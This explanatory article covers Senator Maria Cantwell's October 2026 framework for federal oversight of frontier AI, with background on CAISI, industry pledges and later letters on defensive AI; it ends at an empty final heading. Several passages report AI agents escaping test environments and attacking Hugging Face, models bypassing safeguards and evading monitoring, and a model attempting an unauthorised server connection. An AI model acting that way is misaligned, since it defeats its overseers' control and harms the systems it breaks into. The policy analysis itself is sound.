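# Senator Maria Cantwell's six-part framework for governing frontier AI (October 2026)

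## Frontier AI and federal oversight before October 2026

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for governing frontier AI is a set of six principles for federal oversight of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, published it on 7 October 2026. She wants enforceable federal safety standards for these models, independent audits before release, continuous testing, and mandatory reports of serious failures. The framework contains no legislative text, so it imposes no legal duties. Most of it would be new in federal law, because at the start of that month the United States left the safety of these models largely to the companies that build them.

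### Frontier models and their developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains one model on a very large amount of text and other data, and the same model can then debug software, explain a blood test or look for security flaws in a company's network. This range of uses makes it hard to regulate a model by its use, as governments do with a drug or a car part. Because a leading model may be a cheap one a year later, anyone drafting a law also has to decide which models it applies to (the "covered models"), and proposals differ on which to include.

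A handful of companies do most of this work in the United States. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google has its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI also build their own models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Increasingly, these models work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and visiting websites, instead of answering one question at a time. The strongest models are often not on sale. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, argued that the most dangerous models are those that companies are still training and testing internally. Brad Carson runs an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and is arguing for a position, but his observation matters for any rule that takes effect only at release, because the developer may have been running the model for months by then.

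Much of the argument over federal rules concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harms such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues something its developer did not intend and the developer cannot stop it. Many researchers tie it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop themselves or their successors with little or no human direction. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes this simply as models learning to train stronger models, which then train even stronger ones, faster than people can follow.

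### NIST and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance on good practice in fields including cryptography, building materials and AI. It does not regulate AI and cannot fine a company that ignores its AI guidance. Companies follow the guidance because a customer wants them to or because a contract or law refers to it.

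The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and drafts AI guidance. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and by 12 October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers, and on 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what a model is able to do where the public version might refuse to answer. The tests take place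 in classified environments, and the agreements build on earlier voluntary ones (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). CAISI leads a task force from several agencies that concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (*US to evaluate upcoming models*).

CAISI could not require a developer to submit a model, or delay a release if the results were bad. It also lacked a firm legal footing of its own. Congress had not yet written the centre into law, but in June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called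 $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the job would cost.

That is about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April, the Commerce Department hired and fired a director of the centre within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then filled in as acting director. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Any plan for NIST to write enforceable standards would therefore start with a small office and unsettled leadership.

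Cantwell had worked on the centre's legal status before. With the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, she reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would formally establish CAISI and have it develop standards with industry. Those standards would be voluntary, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Business Software Alliance praised the bill, which suggests that it would require little of their members.

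### The Senate Commerce Committee

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation handles legislation on NIST and on much of the technology industry. Its chair comes from the majority party and in October 2026 was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The chair decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills reach a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Cantwell was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In that role she could draft bills, negotiate and press witnesses, and her views carried weight with colleagues in her own party, but she could not put her own bill on the committee's agenda.

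Getting a bill through the full Senate is harder still. Senators can keep a debate going indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party had 60 seats, so Republicans could not pass an AI law over united Democratic opposition, and a Democratic proposal needed many Republican votes. Certain budget measures are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but safety regulation does not fit easily into one. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of both chambers must override a veto. Talks on AI legislation were under way in the Senate, but little time was left because every unfinished bill would lapse when the Congress ended in early January 2027.

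### What federal law required

At the start of October 2026, no federal statute required frontier developers, as such, to meet a safety standard, submit a model for testing, hire an independent auditor or report a model's dangerous behaviour. General laws, including those on computer crime and consumer protection, still applied to them, but checks specific to frontier models depended on the companies' consent. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists in late September, said that safety claims about AI systems rested entirely on evaluations that the companies produced or on outside assessors whom the companies chose. It gave the example of a serious incident at OpenAI that summer. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident at OpenAI's discretion and on its timetable, and OpenAI set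 the limits of what they could examine.

The White House issued an executive order on AI in June. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not made the framework public by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

Arrangements of this kind depend on voluntary commitments, which are companies' public promises about safety that no law requires them to keep. These promises can change what companies do, particularly when customers, employees or the press are watching. However, a company can drop a promise it finds too expensive, and rivals that never made one have no commitment to keep.

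Some states, including California, had gone further and passed their own frontier AI laws. Federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. The Constitution gives federal law priority where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating in a field at all. If Congress preempted strict state rules and enacted mild federal ones, developers would have fewer duties than before. In the House, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan were already working on a draft that, according to Roll Call, combined safety provisions for frontier models with preemption of many state AI laws.

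### The alarm of September 2026

In July more than 1,000 people signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. According to Thompson, the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The same month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Other developers later reported intrusions of their own. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the pending bill and wanted a markup in September.

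On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon specialised in training new models and had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

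Coxon was offering an insider's judgement, and press accounts of his posts do not describe any new test result or internal document. He was not the first to leave a leading laboratory over safety, but the reply from a colleague who stayed was unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), wrote "Jacob is correct" and said that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger also acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

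Politicians reacted within a day. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said on 9 September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Thompson wrote on 10 September that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad were calling for new safety rules.

Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on Saturday 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he gave two reasons. First, he believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a group of agents with the same disposition and more skill might be able to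 take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

That forecast is one well-placed person's extrapolation, and it assumes that capabilities keep climbing at the new rate while alignment and security do not catch up. The incident is evidence only that the disposition existed in one set of agents under test. Under the pacing Amodei asked for, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models without halting training, and outside evaluators would confirm that the work was done. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

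Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, a practice he compared to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where existing law prevented this. The third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be hard to verify.

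Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both endorsed the essay the same day. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. The three men agreed that the industry should slow down, but in the replies Berkowitz quotes, neither Altman nor Musk asked for legislation. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with the power to block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe.

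The warnings drew criticism. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Jason Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, objected that talk of future catastrophe distracts regulators from harms that AI already causes, including disinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots. He criticized the executives' framing, and he had no faith that they would restrain themselves without rules.

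On 17 September Carson asked Congress to require incident reports covering internal training and testing, guarantee access for independent auditors working with government examiners, and set binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. An AI Kill Switch Act was also before the Senate. It would require developers to build systems that can be slowed, paused or turned off.

The administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing"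 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He did not say how the government would check that the companies complied. The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

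## What Cantwell proposed and why

Cantwell published her framework on 7 October 2026, eight days after the companies signed their accord at the White House. Both include independent auditors, but Cantwell's would check models against standards written by federal experts rather than assess a company's own controls. Developers would wait for the result before releasing a covered model.

### The six principles and their aims

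According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a press release from the committee's Democrats, the principles "must drive the legislative and executive actions" against catastrophic risks and other AI harms. Cantwell is therefore asking something of the president and the agencies as well as of Congress, although a general duty to pass an audit before release would probably need a statute. The release names the six principles, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) fills in much of what they contain:

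1. Clear, enforceable federal safety standards for developing and deploying frontier AI. NIST would write them, and they would have to address catastrophic risks.
2. Continuous testing, reviewing and auditing. Government and independent experts would keep checking that models meet the standards.
3. Transparency and accountability. Developers would publicly disclose potential risks and what they do to reduce them, report safety incidents, and face consequences for violations.
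4. Public-private partnerships for the public good. Government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" that protects against AI-powered cyberattacks.
5. Protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI. This principle takes in children's use of AI products, money for worker training, and the use of AI in "consequential decisions", a term that usually means decisions about things like jobs, loans and medical care.
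6. Global cooperation under American leadership. The United States would get other countries to adopt and uphold common standards for safety and security.

The fifth principle applies well beyond frontier AI. A bank may turn down a loan with the help of a fairly simple model, and no test for bioweapons knowledge would show whether the bank treated the applicant fairly. By including this principle, Cantwell avoids choosing between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with the harm AI does now, a choice that critics such as Jason Millar complain about. As a result, the parts of her framework need quite different legal tools.

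Cantwell presents reducing these harms and keeping the United States ahead in AI as a single goal. She said America can lead by building systems that are "not only more capable, but safer and more secure". She did not explain in the release why safer systems would help a country lead, but her earlier remarks suggest some reasons. In a March statement published in AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), she said a federal standard should give consumers, businesses and communities "genuine assurance" that AI is safe to use. People are more likely to buy a product they trust. At a September 2025 hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan, she also spoke of "creating a U.S. framework that is adopted globally", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement at Today’s Hearing*. American companies would then sell abroad under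 rules they already met at home.

The difficulty with this reasoning is that an audit before release delays a model, while a competitor in a country without audits does not have to wait. Whether the delay would make the United States lose its lead depends on how long the audits take and how far ahead its companies are. Cantwell estimated neither in her statement on 7 October.

The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026), a Seattle Times report, linked a fresh push for action by Congress to rapid changes in AI, growing public anxiety, and calls from parts of the industry for government to step in. The industry calls were recent, since Amodei's essay was less than four weeks old. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) noted that states, technology companies and the White House were pursuing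 separate, uncoordinated efforts.

### How the parts would work together

The principles imply an order of events, though they are not a timetable. Suppose a company is training a model that may turn out to be good enough at biology to help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

By then, NIST would have written a standard for that risk with other federal agencies, and would update it as AI changed. According to the release, the standards should be measurable. An auditor can confirm that a model refused, say, 998 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but can hardly confirm that its developer was careful enough. Since NIST is not a regulator, Congress would also have to give the standards legal force, either by granting NIST new powers or by having another agency enforce them.

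Outside experts would then test the model. A Democratic committee aide, who spoke to Roll Call anonymously, suggested how government and private testers might divide the work. Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. A third-party tester, the aide said, might have the right expertise to test whether agents will deceive their operators and escape their test environment. These were only examples, and a bill could divide the work differently.

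Testing and auditing are separate steps. Testers try to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. An auditor uses such evidence to decide whether the model meets the standard. If it does, the company can release it. If it doesn't, the company would presumably have to fix the problem and return to the auditor, though a company that disagreed with the decision would want a way to appeal.

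The checks would continue after a model's release. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and users find unforeseen ways around safeguards. An audit result can therefore go out of date while the model is still on sale, so Cantwell has good reason to emphasize continuous testing. Developers would have to report serious incidents and would face consequences if they had broken the rules.

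The sequence has a weakness before release, because an audit timed for a model's release might have come too late to prevent the July escape at OpenAI. Cantwell's first principle covers development as well as deployment, and she lists agents escaping from secure testing environments among the risks that the standards must address. A developer could therefore break a standard months before the audit was due, and the audit requirement does not provide for anyone to monitor developers at that stage. Testing could provide that monitoring if it began early enough and the testers had access to models still in training. The reporting duty would also help, but only after an incident.

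### From voluntary to mandatory standards

According to the release, Cantwell has promoted many of her principles for years. This is fair for standards, testing and international cooperation, which all appear in bills she sponsored earlier, although the standards in those bills were voluntary.

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had worked on the original FUTURE of AI Act, which created the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise the government. While Cantwell still chaired the Commerce Committee, she, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn introduced a first version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have authorised the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*.

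In 2025, with Republicans in the majority, Cantwell was still pressing for speed. At a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", she said, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best." The witnesses included Sam Altman and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD. Cantwell wanted policies that would help an open American AI standard win worldwide, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* presents the hearing as a push to get American AI adopted abroad faster. In her opening statement at the September 2025 hearing, she summed up the right direction for Congress as education, standards, technology, innovation and exports. She did not list safety, though standards can serve safety as well as trade.

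The four senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The new bill, S. 3952, has five parts. The first would establish CAISI in law and have it develop performance benchmarks and standards for documenting AI systems. Under the second, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy would set up testbeds with companies, where developers could look for limitations and security risks in their systems. The other three would offer prizes for solving hard technical problems, open government datasets to the public, and form a coalition with allies on standards and research.

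The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement included praise for S. 3952 from trade associations and a range of other groups. Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation, which by September was asking for binding standards, welcomed the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said it got the federal role in AI policy "exactly right". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted Congress to pass the bill and then legislate on AI's full impact on workers and families.

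Cantwell's statement a month later is harder to interpret. After the White House proposed a national AI standard, she told AI & Tech Brief that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". In that debate, a federal standard could mean a safety rule or, as the administration wanted, a uniform national law to replace the states' own. Her statement is compatible with either meaning, and she knew both well from 2025, when she was the lead Democratic negotiator and Republicans twice tried to preempt state AI laws. She did not say whether companies would have to comply with the standard, and she did not endorse any of the White House's provisions. The newsletter took her words mainly as a sign that negotiations were possible, which mattered because Republicans needed at least seven Senate Democrats to pass anything.

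By the summer, Cantwell was openly arguing against leaving safety to the companies. On 30 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI in communications networks. Cantwell used her time to ask Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, about frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026) lists the other witnesses as a Nebraska utility commissioner, the head of a broadband trade association and an engineer from Cisco. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), she moves from the Hugging Face attack to engineered pathogens, uranium enrichment and designs for nuclear triggers. She feared that advanced models would give many more people around the world access to such knowledge.

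Ramzanali recommended hardening critical infrastructure, testing models before deployment, and studying all the steps each threat requires. To make a biological weapon, for example, someone with instructions from a model would still have to obtain biological agents and perhaps use a remote laboratory, and the government could watch for threats at those points as well. He thought the government should do the testing because it employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts, many of them at the national laboratories.

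Cantwell agreed. She said some people were proposing a "self-certification model" in which the country just has to go fast. She thought the country instead needed to agree quickly on the right layers of security. When Ramzanali said that no other field answers massive safety and national security concerns with paperwork, she replied that self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation". She named no case, but her committee knew the Boeing 737 MAX well. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

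The aviation comparison supports part of Cantwell's case by showing what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on a manufacturer to check its own product. But the aviation agency had detailed standards and decades of experience testing aircraft against them, and AI testers don't have either yet. Ramzanali's agreement doesn't add much support, because Cantwell told him "we invited you here because we thought you could help us".

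Cantwell's staff described the exchange more strongly than she did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that she insisted the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models. In the transcript, she said that people should not be afraid of national security organisations "being involved" and that the work often takes some of the smartest people in government. She had not yet said that a model should pass an audit before release.

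In mid-September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, Cantwell said Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing for frontier models. Schlosser (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*, reported the remark alongside her warnings about recent security breaches. Those three years began in September 2023, and Cantwell controlled the Commerce Committee's agenda as its chair until January 2025, more than a year into them. The bill she was promoting at the time centred on a voluntary institute.

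The October framework keeps NIST in the central role it had in Cantwell's earlier bills, but would require companies to follow the standards. She seems to have genuinely changed her mind, and fairly recently. The Hugging Face attack is the most likely cause, since she cited it soon afterwards and it took up much of the July exchange. Politics may also have contributed, because a senator whose party's votes are needed has reason to ask for more than she expects to get.

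### What is still undecided

Roll Call noted that the framework contrasts with the voluntary standards and self-regulation that the White House and some congressional Republicans prefer, but it is not yet a bill. The committee aide said it could become more than one bill and that the aim is bipartisan legislation. Splitting it up would let senators who support cyber defence or worker training vote for those parts without accepting mandatory audits. It would also make it easier for Congress to pass the popular parts and drop the rest.

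The penalties are also undecided. The aide said the enforcement mechanism "will have to come out during discussions" with other members and could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Companies cannot judge what they would risk by violating the framework until they know whether Cantwell has in mind penalties such as a fine for a late report or a prison sentence for hiding a dangerous model.

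It is also unclear which models would need an audit, because the release applies the requirement to covered models without defining them in that passage. The nearest guide is its call for standards for "AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm". This would be awkward as a legal definition, because someone would have to test a model to learn whether the law applied to it. Lawmakers could instead set a threshold based on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed an audit, but the law would miss any dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

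Someone must also choose and pay the auditors. Cantwell wants them to be independent, but an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer hires it and can replace it, and an auditor assigned by the government needs public money or an industry fee. The six principles, as worded in the release, don't mention state laws either, although Ted Cruz had recently said that a federal standard would need to address the "burgeoning patchwork" of them.

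Cantwell had no part in the talks on the AI bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was preparing, so her influence over these choices depended partly on the November midterm elections. If the Democrats won the Senate, she could become chair again, and Roll Call suggested that the framework might set the tone for her return.

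## Cyber defence, children, workers and international standards

Cantwell's fourth principle addresses how hospitals, banks and water companies can withstand attackers who have capable AI. An audit before release can keep a dangerous model off the American market, but it can't stop attackers from using a model they already have or one that a foreign company has put online for anyone to download. Her fifth and sixth principles concern children, job applicants and foreign governments, and are less directly about the release of frontier models.

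### Defensive AI

A defensive AI tool might read the code of a hospital's booking software, find a flaw that would let a stranger in, write a fix and test whether it breaks anything else. Another might watch the hospital's network and cut off a connection that looks like an intruder's. Attackers can use the same models to search for the same flaw, so the hospital's security depends heavily on who finds it first and how fast the hospital can install the fix.

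OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published two weeks after Cantwell's framework, argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can benefit from advanced AI before strong attacking capabilities become widely available. OpenAI sells the models that defenders would use, and its own agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is hardly neutral. Still, it wants governments to require developers, model hosts and even users to secure the systems they control, which is stricter than a partnership. Better models won't fix the underfunding of maintenance, which OpenAI concedes has persisted for decades, along with weak access controls.

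Cantwell would also direct the federal government to help states and localities protect "critical infrastructure and essential services", according to Roll Call. Critical infrastructure includes power grids, water supplies and hospitals. AI companies already offer some help. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to join a cyber defence group, capped at 100 members, and look for vulnerabilities with its Mythos model. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the nonprofit began a pilot with OpenAI in September for state and local governments, whose security teams often have limited staff and resources. A small town that learns of a flaw still needs someone to fix it, and a group of 100 can include only a small fraction of the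 roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States.

AI defence tools also carry risks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A utility that buys an AI tool for its defence adds a system that can fail or that an intruder can take over.

The help for states and localities is the most definite part of principle four, because it is an instruction to the government. A bill would have to specify how much help they get and who pays for it. The partnership on defensive AI is less definite, since companies and agencies could work together on almost any terms.

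### The letters from Cantwell and Rounds

Cantwell began pursuing the fourth principle without waiting for a bill. She and Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton and Michael Kratsios on 13 October, six days after she published the framework. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

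The senators asked for a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wanted NIST and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) to speed up their work on standards, and the administration to give CAISSI the money and expertise for it. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test advanced models for serious national security risks, alongside qualified outside testers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they suggested bodies such as the National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation could help develop standards and testbeds for defensive AI.

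Only the request on defensive AI belongs to principle four. The rest follows the framework's first two principles. The senators usefully specify that they want security standards for the environments where companies develop, train and test models and use them internally. These standards would apply months before any audit at release, at a stage when an agent might already try to escape.

The letter has less force than the framework would have if Congress enacted it. Clayton and Kratsios can press agencies to act, but they cannot create a general legal duty to pass an audit. Rounds's signature is good evidence that at least one Republican wants federal standards, more testing and defensive AI, but not that he would vote to hold back a model that failed an audit.

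In October the senators based their argument mainly on the behaviour of AI agents. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken "other unexpected actions". That last category is broad, and the figure counts incidents under examination, so it is a poor guide to how many were serious. More worryingly, according to Johnson's report, such incidents may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff detecting them.

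On 17 November Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again, this time only about cyber defence. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, goes into much more detail about defensive AI. The senators wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, to speed up the use of defensive tools. They wanted the tools to reach banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as the largest technology companies.

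They also asked for controls on the defenders' own agents, because an agent that can repair software can also put dangerous code into it, exceed its instructions or get into systems it should not enter. The senators wanted NIST to lead work on security standards for these agents, including limits on their access, continuous monitoring and secure places to test them. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. A hospital using defensive agents would probably end up relying on AI to monitor them too.

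Finally, they proposed a national "grand challenge", in which government, companies and researchers would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Participants would have to show that they could shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting against it. This is a sensible measure because, as the senators noted, testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. A tool that only finds more flaws could therefore leave a utility with more repairs to make and no more security. Cantwell and Rounds left the task force to work out what money and legal powers the plan would need.

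### Incidents in autumn 2026

In the November letter, the senators cited four recent events, some of which support their case better than others. AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software used by millions of websites, and governments and companies shut down sites to patch them. Some banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts and could not tell whether the customers had sent them. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) also describes this problem. Researchers at the AI company Cohere reported that a Chinese model, Qwen, had tried to connect without authorisation to a server in China during a test. The senators accepted that this did not establish malice.

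The senators described large-scale data breaches in only the remaining one of their four examples, a run of cyberattacks on companies and financial institutions in Japan. They wrote of threats "bolstered by the power of AI", but gave no figures and did not say what part AI had played in these attacks. Cirrone (2026), in *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*, presented the letter as following nationwide technology, bank and flight outages, but Cantwell and Rounds mentioned no bank or flight outages in it.

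The PHP flaws are the best argument for principle four. The senators cited a CNN report that the problem could affect up to 70% of websites, and the owners of those sites had to install the patches. An audit of AI models would not have removed flaws that had been in ordinary software for decades. Local governments with few security staff would struggle to patch quickly, so federal help could be useful. But a town might gain more from money to pay someone to install updates than from an advanced AI tool.

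### Children, workers and consequential decisions

Funding for worker training is the most definite of the three subjects in principle five, although a bill would have to specify how much money and for whom. Congress could protect children in many ways, such as requiring age checks, restricting what a chatbot may discuss with a 12-year-old, or making companies liable for harm. Each would lead to a different argument with the industry.

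Hiring is a typical consequential decision. Suppose 400 people apply to a warehouse, and the employer's software scores them and sends 20 names to a manager. The other 380 are rejected because of a score that may reflect past hiring patterns, including discrimination. "Human oversight" could mean that the manager reads every rejected application, checks a sample, or reviews one only when someone complains. Reading them all would be expensive, and waiting for complaints helps only the applicants who know that software turned them down.

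Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that rules requiring human oversight risk relying on vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control. The European Union's AI Act and NIST's framework for managing AI risk already use the term "human oversight". In the warehouse, the manager who sees only the 20 names oversees the process in some sense, but cannot correct a wrongful rejection.

Senators have been more precise about this before. In 2023 the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, under which companies using AI in consequential situations would have to tell people when AI was making decisions about them and give them a right to human review. The framework, which did not become law, also called for strict limits on generative AI involving children.

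The White House's legislative blueprint of March 2026 also included protecting children and developing an "AI-ready workforce", according to Kim's *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* was favourable overall but called the part on workers perhaps the weakest section. The blueprint has much less in common with Cantwell's framework on consequential decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* criticised the White House for offering no affirmative rights to people whom AI systems assess for jobs, housing or credit.

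### Standards abroad

The Senate Commerce Committee's heading for Cantwell's sixth principle calls for US-led cooperation in "adopting and upholding" common standards, but does not name a treaty, international body or other mechanism.

Adopting a standard is easier than upholding it. A country can adopt one without a treaty, by writing it into national law or having its government buy only products that meet it. Upholding it means finding out whether other countries comply, which is hard when the evidence is inside a rival's data centres.

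Cantwell's other work suggests two ways to do this. Her bill with Young would form a coalition with allies on standards and research. She has also supported direct talks with China. In September, she and 16 colleagues called on President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

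Allies would probably agree sooner than China, but a coalition of allies would leave out the main competitor. An agreement with China could answer the complaint that audits slow only American companies, provided each side could check on the other. Amodei had already warned that this would be hard. Either way, the sixth principle depends heavily on the first, because the United States would be in a poor position to ask other governments for binding rules while its own companies followed voluntary ones.

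### Whether the wider scope helps the framework pass

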